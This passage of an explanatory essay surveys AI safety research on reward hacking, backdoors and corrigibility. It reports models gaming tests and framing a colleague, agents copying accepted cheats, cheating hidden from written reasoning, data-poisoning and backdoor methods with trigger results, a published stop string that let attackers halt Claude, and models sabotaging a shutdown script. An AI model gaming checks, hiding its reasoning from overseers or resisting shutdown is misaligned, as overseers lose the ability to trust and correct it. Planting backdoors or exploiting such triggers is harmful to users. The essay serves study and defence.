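FAR.AI, a research organisation involved in the Go work, rates the risk of exploitation as high both for learned reward models and for schemes in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems. It rates the risk as lower for training a system to imitate examples, because the system is not trying to get a high score. Tools that only inspect a finished system are also safer, although if developers use the results to decide which training runs to keep, they create some selection pressure towards systems that exploit the tools.

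In March 2023, the authors personally estimated a 20 per cent chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transformed society, and a 35 per cent chance that they never would. They counted the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how models' cheating changes as they gain abilities and tools. At the simplest level, a model flatters people or pads its answers. It may also invent reasoning to justify an answer it guessed, exploit the blind spots of an AI judge, or alter the tests and records people use to check its work. Altering tests and records is already a form of tampering, so a system could move from hacking its reward to seizing control of it without any clear change of purpose.

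### Do larger reward models resist better?

If larger reward models were harder to fool, scaling them up might solve this problem. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tested three sizes from one family of strong reward models. In most of the attacks, a program edited an answer that people had rejected until it scored higher than the one they preferred. The last attack in the table inserted an unrelated sentence into a good answer and counted as a success if the score rose at all.

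| Attack | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes to letters and words | 86.0% | 57.3% | 84.0% |
| Word changes guided by the model's parameters | 86.3% | 68.3% | 88.0% |
| Replacement with plausible words | 95.0% | 89.7% | 93.7% |
| Insertion of an unrelated sentence | 0.46% | 0.56% | 2.01% |

The middle-sized model resisted most of the attacks better than the other two, and the largest was about as vulnerable as the smallest. Larger models were not reliably more robust in these tests, but three models are too few to establish a trend, and developers use models larger than these.

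Targeted training helped more. When Tamber and colleagues trained another reward model on a mixture of attacks, the success rate of random changes fell from 93.3 to 62.7 per cent, and that of inserted sentences from 2.33 to 0.03 per cent, but plausible word replacements still worked 97 per cent of the time. Training against one kind of attack often gave little protection against another. Weak tests could also make a defence look much better than it was. In a related search model, a brief attack succeeded 9 per cent of the time after defensive training, and a longer one 78 per cent.

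Tamber and colleagues then used the hardened reward models to train language models. An AI judge compared answers from a model trained with the most strongly hardened reward model and a model trained with the ordinary one. It preferred the first model's answers 45.8 per cent of the time and the second's 38.9 per cent of the time, and rated the rest as ties. The two reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary benchmarks, so the hardened one probably did better because it was more difficult to exploit. However, the judge was also a language model and might have had its own blind spots.

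### What a system learns from cheating

A system that learns to cheat on tests may pick up other bad behaviour. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that had learned reward hacking in the company's coding environments also sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious people. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because training on one narrow behaviour produces broader misbehaviour that nobody trained for.

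Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce the result with freely available models. Reward hacking appeared consistently, but the wider misbehaviour did not. In one scenario, a trading assistant learned that its firm would expand its role if one more human manager broke the rules, and it could invent a violation. One of their most misaligned models framed a colleague in 65 per cent of these trials, but misbehaved in only 4 per cent of trials in a scenario about disrupting a monitoring system. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports hacking without severe misbehaviour of this kind.

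Golechha and colleagues also found that some models learned to cheat while their written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem, so overseers who read the reasoning could miss the cheating. These models were trained with a common penalty for drifting too far from their original behaviour.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found clearer effects in Llama-3.3-70B and tested two ways of preventing them. The first was to describe reward hacking as acceptable in the training prompt. The model still learned to cheat, but in other situations it behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. This suggests that the effect of reward depends partly on how the model interprets the rewarded behaviour. Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from the same method on their models.

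In the second, Jose and Stastny began by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model seemed persuaded, as it defended this view in debate and approved of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents.

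In a separate test, similar documents linked reward hacking to a style of moral reasoning that the model had not previously associated with it. Jose and Stastny suggest that such documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one. They tested only one model in one environment, but the result still gives overseers a reason not to rely on what a system says about reward when they predict what it will learn from reward.

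### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up reward hacking from one another without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, mostly with GPT-5.6 Luna, in which agents received programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions prohibited writing code aimed at particular tests and required agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it got past the faulty test.

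Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier work. Ninety-four per cent of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted" cheated themselves, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. In teams that started with an empty record, a third of the agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this cheating to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When he gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated.

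These agents received no reward for cheating, and their parameters never changed. Vaid suggests that they took the label as permission, and some of them said so in their reasoning. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when a line was added stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But the record also showed agents how to cheat, which may have been enough to lead some of them to do it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

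Seeing an accepted cheat could make agents more likely to cheat on a later problem, even when the record for that problem was empty. Within a single conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39 per cent, so most of the effect did not carry over.

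Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, without labels. He planted one agent that always cheated. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. The spread depended heavily on the task. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds, while on another all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

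It also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another group's finding that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may change with the setting. Every task in his experiments was a programming problem with a faulty test, and he planted the first cheat in most of them.

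An attacker might therefore be able to misdirect a team of agents without access to their rewards. A single bad example with a forged mark of approval could be enough, even without the instructions that a prompt injection contains. Overseers can use the same channel, but timing matters. After a warning from an honest agent, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied one that the record had already marked as accepted.

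## Weaknesses planted in training

People can deliberately plant a backdoor in a model during training, which is a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Backdoors are the closest thing researchers have built to Casper's Achilles heel, because whoever plants one chooses both the failure and the situation that causes it. Experiments with backdoors can therefore test whether people can implant a weakness, whether it lasts, and whether it leaves ordinary performance intact.

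### How a backdoor gets in

Training adjusts a language model's parameters to make the training text more probable. If an attacker adds documents in which a rare trigger always comes before some behaviour, training will link the two. Hardly any other text contains the trigger, so the rest of training does little to weaken the link.

Most of the text for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, comes from the public web, where anyone can post documents. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1 per cent, which would be an enormous amount for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

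The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. The documents were meant to plant a harmless behaviour, which was to produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

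Perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words), so 250 of them contained about 420,000. That was 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016 per cent for the largest, which were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the text. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution.

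The same pattern appeared when they planted a switch from English to German, and when they poisoned fine-tuning, a later stage that uses a smaller set of chosen examples. In fine-tuning, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They did not test models above 13 billion parameters in these pretraining runs, or check whether the backdoors would survive the training that turns a model into an assistant.

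### Does later training remove it?

The best-known evidence on persistence dates from 2024, when Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built "sleeper agents". Some of these models wrote secure code unless a trigger was present, in which case they wrote code with deliberate flaws. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the trigger increased vulnerabilities by up to five times, and that several kinds of safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. One of these was adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better, so that unsafe models looked safe in tests. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, the result doesn't show that models become deceptive on their own.

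Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor from pretraining to a finished agent. They trained models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned, and then used three stages of clean training to teach the models to operate a computer by typing commands. The poisoned data was designed to make the models issue a command that would let an attacker run programs on the user's machine.

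One of their triggers was a kind of text that can occur naturally in a user's request. With 32 attempts at each test prompt, the finished agents issued the command at least once on 13.1 per cent of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9 per cent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 per cent at 4 billion. A rare trigger that an attacker would have to insert worked on only 10.5 per cent of prompts, even in the largest model. Hu and colleagues expect the most advanced models to be at least as vulnerable, but they lacked the resources to test anything near their size.

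Their backdoor also needed many more poisoned documents than the gibberish backdoor. With 2,500 documents, ten times the number that was enough for Souly and colleagues, the rare trigger worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts in a single run.

Many developers start from a model that someone else has trained. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), Zhan, Lyu and colleagues planted a backdoor in three models and then trained them as an unsuspecting developer might. They first fine-tuned the models on examples of software work, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards completed tasks. They also tested a version that the attacker had strengthened before release. The table shows how often the trigger worked.

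| Model size (parameters) | At release | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Strengthened version, after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, but reinforcement learning removed almost none of what was left. Unlike in Hu and colleagues' experiment, larger models did not retain the backdoor more reliably. The percentages in the two studies are not directly comparable, because Zhan and colleagues made only one attempt per prompt. A trigger that works 7 per cent of the time would be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, but too unreliable for an overseer.

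### Finding and disabling backdoors

Safety training acts on a model's behaviour, so it can do little to correct bad behaviour that never appears during training. Several groups have instead examined the models' internals.

*Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a simple method Anthropic found for detecting prompts that would set off the backdoor in its own sleeper agents. The researchers recorded a model's internal activity after two short exchanges, one in which the assistant said it was a helpful AI and one in which it said it was not. The difference between the two recordings gave them a direction along which to score new prompts. More than 99 per cent of the time, a prompt that would set off the backdoor scored higher than one that would not.

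The method used no information about the trigger. However, the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 per cent, which suggests that the signal was unusually easy to find. The researchers warn that this may be a side effect of how they planted the backdoors, and that a model that became deceptive in another way might not show it.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that reconstructs likely triggers. Backdoored models tend to reproduce fragments of the examples that poisoned them, and the scanner searches these fragments for text that draws an abnormal share of the model's attention and makes its output unusually predictable. Incomplete or garbled versions of a trigger often activate the backdoor too, so the scanner need not find the exact one. Microsoft tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters and reports few false alarms.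 It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and less well when the trigger causes open-ended behaviour such as writing insecure code.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to test how well a defender could recover a trigger. The defender could inspect the parameters and knew what bad behaviour to look for, but had no training data and no clean copy of the model. Three automated searches that adjusted a prompt until the model misbehaved found general jailbreaks but never the trigger.

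Trying about 24,000 candidates one at a time revealed the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the trigger on the list. A defender could do the same for any single-token trigger by trying the model's whole vocabulary. For a five-token phrase, even a vocabulary of 24,000 would give 24,000<sup>5</sup>, or about 8 × 10<sup>21</sup>, possibilities.

A search can be useful without finding the exact trigger. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found phrases closely related to a sleeper agent's trigger. None of them activated the agent's hidden behavior, but an auditor could use them to decide where to look next.

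Disabling a backdoor requires finding the part of the network that controls it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless backdoors that make a model switch from English to French or German. Some internal features indicated almost perfectly whether the trigger was present but did not necessarily control the switch. Turning off certain other features suppressed the switch, and activating some features caused it without any trigger.

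*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that, in a similar model, the trigger's signal passes through the middle layers in a form unrelated to the model's usual representation of language. A monitor checking those layers for French would still detect English.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

These methods all depend on the backdoor leaving some trace. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors leave no trace that any efficient test could find. In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a small detail, perhaps the last digits of the amount requested.

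The first construction uses digital signatures. Someone with a secret key can sign any message, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the secret key. The company adds a check to the classifier that treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise, it works normally.

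If only one 128-bit number is a valid signature for a given message, a tester guessing at random would need about 2<sup>128</sup>, or 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>, attempts to find it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient tester without the key can find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers disagree. Like much of modern cryptography, the proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

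Someone who examined the network might still notice the signature check. The second construction hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has all the parameters and training data, but it covers only certain simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers. The company replaces these with numbers that look random but contain a pattern only it knows. In one version, detecting the pattern would be as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. An efficient solution to those problems would remove the guarantee. Anyone who saw one application before and after the alteration could also work out the key and use it.

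This second result does not extend to language models, because training changes the random numbers these models start with. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor of this kind could survive such training. They do show how to build a network that ordinary further training leaves unchanged, which would protect a signature backdoor.

It may still be possible to neutralise a backdoor that is undetectable. Adding random noise to each input can stop the backdoor from working, if the owner knows roughly how large the attacker's alterations are. A client could also supply the random numbers used in training and demand proof that the company followed the agreed procedure.

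The theorem assumes that the attacker does the training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot get the same protection. If training on those examples teaches a model to recognise triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training to get a trigger detector. If the rule for recognising triggers is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's model will not learn it either.

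Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this result. The attacker's and defender's success rates rose together when the rule was learnable and stayed at chance when it was not. The proof assumes the defender has correctly labelled examples of triggered inputs, which may be hard to get in practice. It also does not cover someone who can edit the parameters directly, as an overseer planting a secret off switch could.

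### Does the weakness stay narrow?

A backdoor is hard to notice if the model otherwise behaves normally, as some backdoored models do. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3 per cent for a clean model. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the attacker's command in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts.

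Other backdoors have obvious side effects. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, the model with 30 billion parameters solved 33.7 per cent of a set of software problems before they planted the backdoor and 6.7 per cent afterwards. The training used to plant the backdoor may have caused this drop, rather than the backdoor itself, but a developer who compared the two models would notice it either way. Hughes and colleagues found that some of their poisoned models became easy to jailbreak in general, which could alert a defender who never found the trigger.

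Triggers can also be less specific than the attacker intended. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger could produce the harmful responses. But the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted in fine-tuning rarely responded to similar-looking triggers, so how specific a trigger is seems to depend on the model and the method.

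Emergent misalignment, which also appeared in some of the reward-hacking experiments, is the clearest case of narrow training having broad effects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary (2026), the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humanity, to about 20 per cent of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none.

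*Emergent Misalignment*, an earlier paper by Betley and colleagues, found that the wider misbehaviour did not appear when the training examples gave an innocent reason for the insecure code, such as a security lesson. The model therefore seems to learn something about the kind of character that would write such code, as well as how to write it.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this explanation. It identifies a pattern of internal activity, present before fine-tuning, that carries the broad misalignment. Blocking the pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding it to a model with no bad training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. Editing the parameters after fine-tuning did not remove the tendency to give misaligned answers.

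The effect also occurs with training data other than code and in models other than GPT-4o. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. Shifting the model's internal activity towards honesty lowered the rate to 20.8 per cent at best. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the effect varies between questions, and that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning partly predicts how aligned its answer will be afterwards.

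Good behaviour does not seem to spread as easily. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This may be compatible with emergent misalignment. Research cited in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) found that a model trained on bad examples can more easily learn to behave badly in general than to behave badly on only one task. In character training, the general solution may not be easier, because a model can often satisfy the training by learning how to behave in the situations it covers.

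The training conditions also differ. The same paper cites researchers who think fine-tuning on narrow data alone is an unrealistic stand-in for full training and recommend mixing in harmless examples.

In either case, the trainer does not fully control how far a lesson spreads. Harmful lessons may be the worst choice for anyone who wants a weakness to stay narrow. This was one reason the researchers studying the language-switching trigger chose a harmless behaviour. It would also matter for the beneficial backdoors that *Backdoor4Good* (2026) surveys.

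### A documented stop string

At least one developer has published text that made its models stop. In 2025, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a documentation page for programmers, listed a test string that forced Claude to refuse. Classifiers check Claude's output as it appears and cut it off if they detect a possible breach of Anthropic's policies. Programmers could use the string to check that their software handled such an interruption, without writing a prohibited request.

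Outsiders could use the string too, as Frichette explains in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service*. An attacker who placed it in a document or message that Claude would read could halt Claude's task, and Claude would keep refusing until someone removed the string from the conversation history. A company that relied on Claude to review code or enforce its rules could lose that service to anyone able to send Claude text. Since the documentation attributes these refusals to classifiers, a more capable model would probably have been just as vulnerable.

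The string was therefore a deliberate weakness with a rare trigger and no apparent effect on ordinary use, though nothing suggests that Anthropic had to train it into Claude. Frichette reports that the string had stopped working by May 2026, after Anthropic changed the system, and a later version of Anthropic's page no longer lists it.

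## Corrigibility: accepting shutdown and correction

The string that halted Claude seems to have worked regardless of what Claude was trying to do. A corrigible system would choose to stop when told to, and would neither resist nor seek shutdown or correction. Overseers could stop or correct such a system openly and as often as they liked, whereas a secret trigger may stop working once the system learns of it. Corrigibility is difficult to achieve because most goals give a system a reason to stay on.

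### Why most goals favour staying on

Suppose a delivery robot scores 100 points for finishing its round and nothing if someone switches it off first, and the chance of that is 20 per cent. Disabling the switch would take time and reduce its score by 5 points. The robot's expected score is 80 points if it leaves the switch alone and 95 if it disables it, so it would prefer to disable the switch even if it had no fear of shutdown.

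In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argue that almost any goal gives a system an incentive to resist shutdown, because it can usually achieve more of what it values by continuing to run. A system that learns its programmers meant to give it a different goal also has a reason to stop them from correcting the mistake, because adopting the new goal would serve its current one badly. It might pretend to have the intended goal until it is too powerful to correct.

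Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks this argument needs further assumptions. A system may have many goals, possibly including respect for people's wishes. If the delivery robot lost 50 points whenever it defied its owner, disabling the switch would be worth only 45 points, so the robot would leave it alone. Thorstad adds that arguments about human extinction require a system to resist shutdown when its actions would cause a catastrophe, which would ruin many of the goals it might have.

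Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar make a more formal argument, which Thorstad also disputes. They assume that a system is equally likely to learn any reward rule that fits its training. If a rule favours shutdown in some new situation, swapping its reward for being off with its reward for a state the system can keep returning to creates another rule that fits the training just as well. Under that second rule, a system that gives enough weight to future rewards would prefer to stay on. The more such states there are, the smaller the share of rules that favour shutdown.

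Thorstad replies that training does constrain behaviour in new situations. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never come across one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to an earlier proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues. It argues that the effects of most rearrangements of an agent's values reveal little about how the agent will behave with the values it has. These replies weaken the proofs more than they weaken the simple argument about the robot. Training does carry over to new situations, but the experiments on emergent misalignment show that it can do so in ways the trainers did not intend.

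### Five requirements

Soares and colleagues set out what a system with a shutdown button should do:

1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It does not try to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It does not press the button itself or try to get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other systems, including its own successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

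Soares and colleagues argue that penalising the system for breaking these rules leaves the original incentive in place. A system that loses points for deceiving its programmers still gains if they believe something false, so it has a reason to look for ways of influencing them that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare the penalty to a refrigerating element added to a toaster that burns bread, to counteract the heating coil. Thorstad's robot would be safer if it valued its owner's wishes for their own sake, but the builders would have to instil that value reliably.

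### Utility indifference

A more direct approach is to reward the system for shutting down, but the reward has to be the right size. Suppose the delivery robot gets 60 points if someone switches it off. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 92 points, and disabling it is still worth 95, so the robot would still disable it. If the reward were 150 points, the robot would do best by switching itself off at once. A robot that couldn't reach its own switch might misbehave to get someone else to switch it off.

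A reward of 100 removes both incentives, but only while the robot expects to score 100. If it finds a better route and expects 130, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.8 × 130 + 0.2 × 100 = 124, and disabling it is worth 125.

Utility indifference, a technique that Stuart Armstrong proposed, solves this by adjusting the reward as the system's prospects change. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the system takes an action, someone presses the button or does not, and the system acts again. Let U<sub>N</sub> be the utility function for normal work and U<sub>S</sub> one that rewards shutting down. The system maximises:

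U<sub>N</sub>, if nobody presses the button

U<sub>S</sub> + f, if somebody does

The compensating term f depends on the first action:

f = E(U<sub>N</sub> | not pressed) − E(U<sub>S</sub> | pressed)

Suppose the system expects 100 units from working normally and 1 unit from shutting down after someone presses the button. Then f is 99, and the system expects 100 units whether or not anyone presses the button. Spending 5 units to disable the button would lower its expectation to 95 in both cases, so it has no reason to disable it. Once somebody presses the button, f is fixed, and the system does best by maximising U<sub>S</sub>, so it shuts down.

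This meets the first requirement but fails the fourth. Suppose the system is writing control software for cranes, and leaving out the code that stops them in a shutdown would save it 1 unit of effort. Its expected utility from normal work would then rise from 100 to 101. If somebody pressed the button, the cranes would keep moving and U<sub>S</sub> would fall from 1 to −1,000, but f would rise to 101 + 1,000 = 1,101, bringing the total back to 101. The compensation cancels the harm, so the system leaves out the code.

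The agent therefore won't use any resources to keep its shutdown mechanism working. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists an AI that wants to preserve the switch as one aim of this research, so the formula achieves only part of what its supporters want. Soares and colleagues see this as the harder flaw to fix, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method.

The other flaw is that the system has an incentive to get the button pressed when it receives bad news. Suppose a coin toss will give the system 10 units on heads and nothing on tails. If the system only watches, it expects 5 units. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so E(U<sub>N</sub> | not pressed) is 10, and the compensation makes the pressed case worth 10 as well. The system therefore builds the arm, even though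 the arm cannot affect the coin. This breaks the third requirement and resembles the way evidential decision theory leads people to manage the news. Soares and colleagues suggest that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the flaw.

Casper describes two other approaches. One interrupts the system through an internal trigger that its policy does not control, but frequent interruptions can slow its learning by stopping it from exploring. The other also uses corrective rewards, and has been shown to meet all five requirements if the utility function is in the system's environment rather than in the system. That protection fails if anything, including the system, can alter the function.

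Even with a perfect method of combining the two functions, someone would still have to specify U<sub>S</sub>. If a system is halfway through building a house, stopping all its machinery immediately might endanger people nearby, but dismantling the structure safely might require parts of the system to run for days.

### Is accepting shutdown a weakness?

Casper counts corrigibility as an Achilles heel, but a system that is fully compensated for shutting down loses nothing it values.

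However, utility indifference creates an exploit. Until the system learns whether anyone has pressed the button, it acts as if nobody will. Suppose a stranger offers it a bet that wins $1 if the button stays unpressed and loses $1,000 if somebody presses it. The system will accept, even if a press is 99 per cent likely. The stranger can then take $1,000 from the system's owner by getting the button pressed.

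The system has lost nothing according to its combined utility function, but it has made a terrible bet according to the function for normal work. Its builders have in effect given it a false belief that matters only in unusual situations. This flaw is much closer to Casper's idea of an Achilles heel than the shutdown itself is. An overseer who wanted the shutdown would also get the flaw.

### The off-switch game

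A system that is unsure what people want has a reason of its own to accept shutdown. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed this in 2017 as the off-switch game. Suppose a robot is considering an act that is worth +10 to its owner with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. It can act at once, or propose the act and let her switch it off if she objects. Being switched off is worth 0.

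Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Deferring to an owner who never makes mistakes: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does better by deferring, because she stops it only when the act would be harmful. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, she sometimes blocks a good act and sometimes allows a bad one:

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This exceeds 2 only if e is below 0.4. More generally, with these stakes, the robot would rather defer than act at once only if the owner's error rate is lower than the probability the robot assigns to the act being bad. A robot that was 99 per cent sure of the act would defer only to someone who made mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time. A system that becomes more confident as it learns will therefore have less reason to defer, unless it also comes to see people as more reliable.

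Ryan Carey showed that the robot can fail to be corrigible if its builders give it the wrong model of what people want, and Casper repeats this objection. Suppose a programming error makes the robot certain that the act is worth +10, when it is really worth −10. Acting at once then seems to be worth 10, and deferring seems to be worth 10 − 10e, where e is the robot's estimate of the chance that its owner will make a mistake. If e is above zero, the robot goes ahead, and it interprets her reaching for the switch as a mistake.

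Soares and colleagues had raised a similar concern about a system told to maximise people's internal satisfaction. The system might be uncertain whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and be willing to learn the answer from them. But it would still resist being turned off, because it would have no doubt that it should be drugging people.

Thorstad relies on the same mechanism when he argues that an urgent request to shut down should persuade a system that continuing would be dangerous. This works if the system trusts people's judgement and cares about the harm they fear, but it fails when the system is confidently wrong about what people want, which is when they would most need to shut it down.

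### Having no preference about how long to run

Elliott Thornley, who argued that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid money pumps, wants to use such preferences to make a system safe to switch off. He starts from a theorem that Thorstad sets out. The theorem concerns an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone or make a press more or less likely. Under six assumptions, the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects from staying on, and to cause one if it prefers what it expects from being off.

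One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself. Thorstad doubts this would hold once somebody had asked the agent to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. An agent that respected people's wishes in this way could generally prefer to stay on but still prefer to shut down when asked.

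Thornley's own solution is to remove the preference. His agent has preferences only between trajectories (complete courses of events) of the same length. It prefers collecting five coins in an hour to collecting three in an hour, but has no preference between running for one hour and running for two. Suppose it could spend a coin to block the button. Whether it is going to run for one hour or two, it would be better off keeping the coin, so it has no reason to block the button.

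Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents to behave this way in small grid worlds, simulated boards on which an agent moves from square to square collecting coins. In these worlds, pressing a button makes the game longer. The researchers used a reward that discourages an agent from repeatedly choosing the same length, and scored the results on two measures. Neutrality measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the available lengths:

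−Σ P(length) log<sub>2</sub> P(length)

When a game has two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, and one that chooses the longer game 90 per cent of the time scores 0.47. Usefulness is the average share of available coins the agent collects, given the length it ends up with. Thorstad reports that the trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

Thorstad also thinks neutral agents give up too much. Suppose an agent can collect at most 1 coin in a short game and 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent always extends the game and gets 100 coins. A perfectly neutral agent extends it half the time and averages 50.5, yet its usefulness score is still perfect. Thorstad compares this agent to someone who reasons that he will be better off if he hasn't paid his taxes, whether or not he is going to jail. This reasoning ignores the fact that not paying makes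 jail more likely.

The agent is safe to switch off because it ignores how its actions affect its own lifespan. How much this limits its usefulness depends on the job. It would matter little for a system whose operators decide how long it runs, but a great deal for a robot that has to recharge its own battery. Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one.

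An adversary might try to money-pump these preferences by offering the agent a swap from a long trajectory to a short one, then back to a long one with one coin fewer than the first. Thornley's policy against money pumps would block the second swap, as long as nobody tampers with the agent's memory.

Keeping the preferences stable may be harder. A system that gives up coins for neutrality scores worse when only coins are measured, and further training to maximize total coins would teach it to extend the game again. Ordinary commercial pressure would therefore work against this kind of corrigibility, but it might never affect a planted trigger that doesn't reduce performance in normal use.

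In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) defends the opposite approach of giving a system the goal of being shut down. If the system worked out how to escape human control, it would switch itself off and harm nobody. This approach deliberately breaks the third requirement. Soares and colleagues had warned that such a system might manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein considers that problem less serious than they do.

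### Do language models resist shutdown?

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in 2025 that some language models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. In the published study, as Thorstad summarises it, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model was told that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut down its machine. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of trials.

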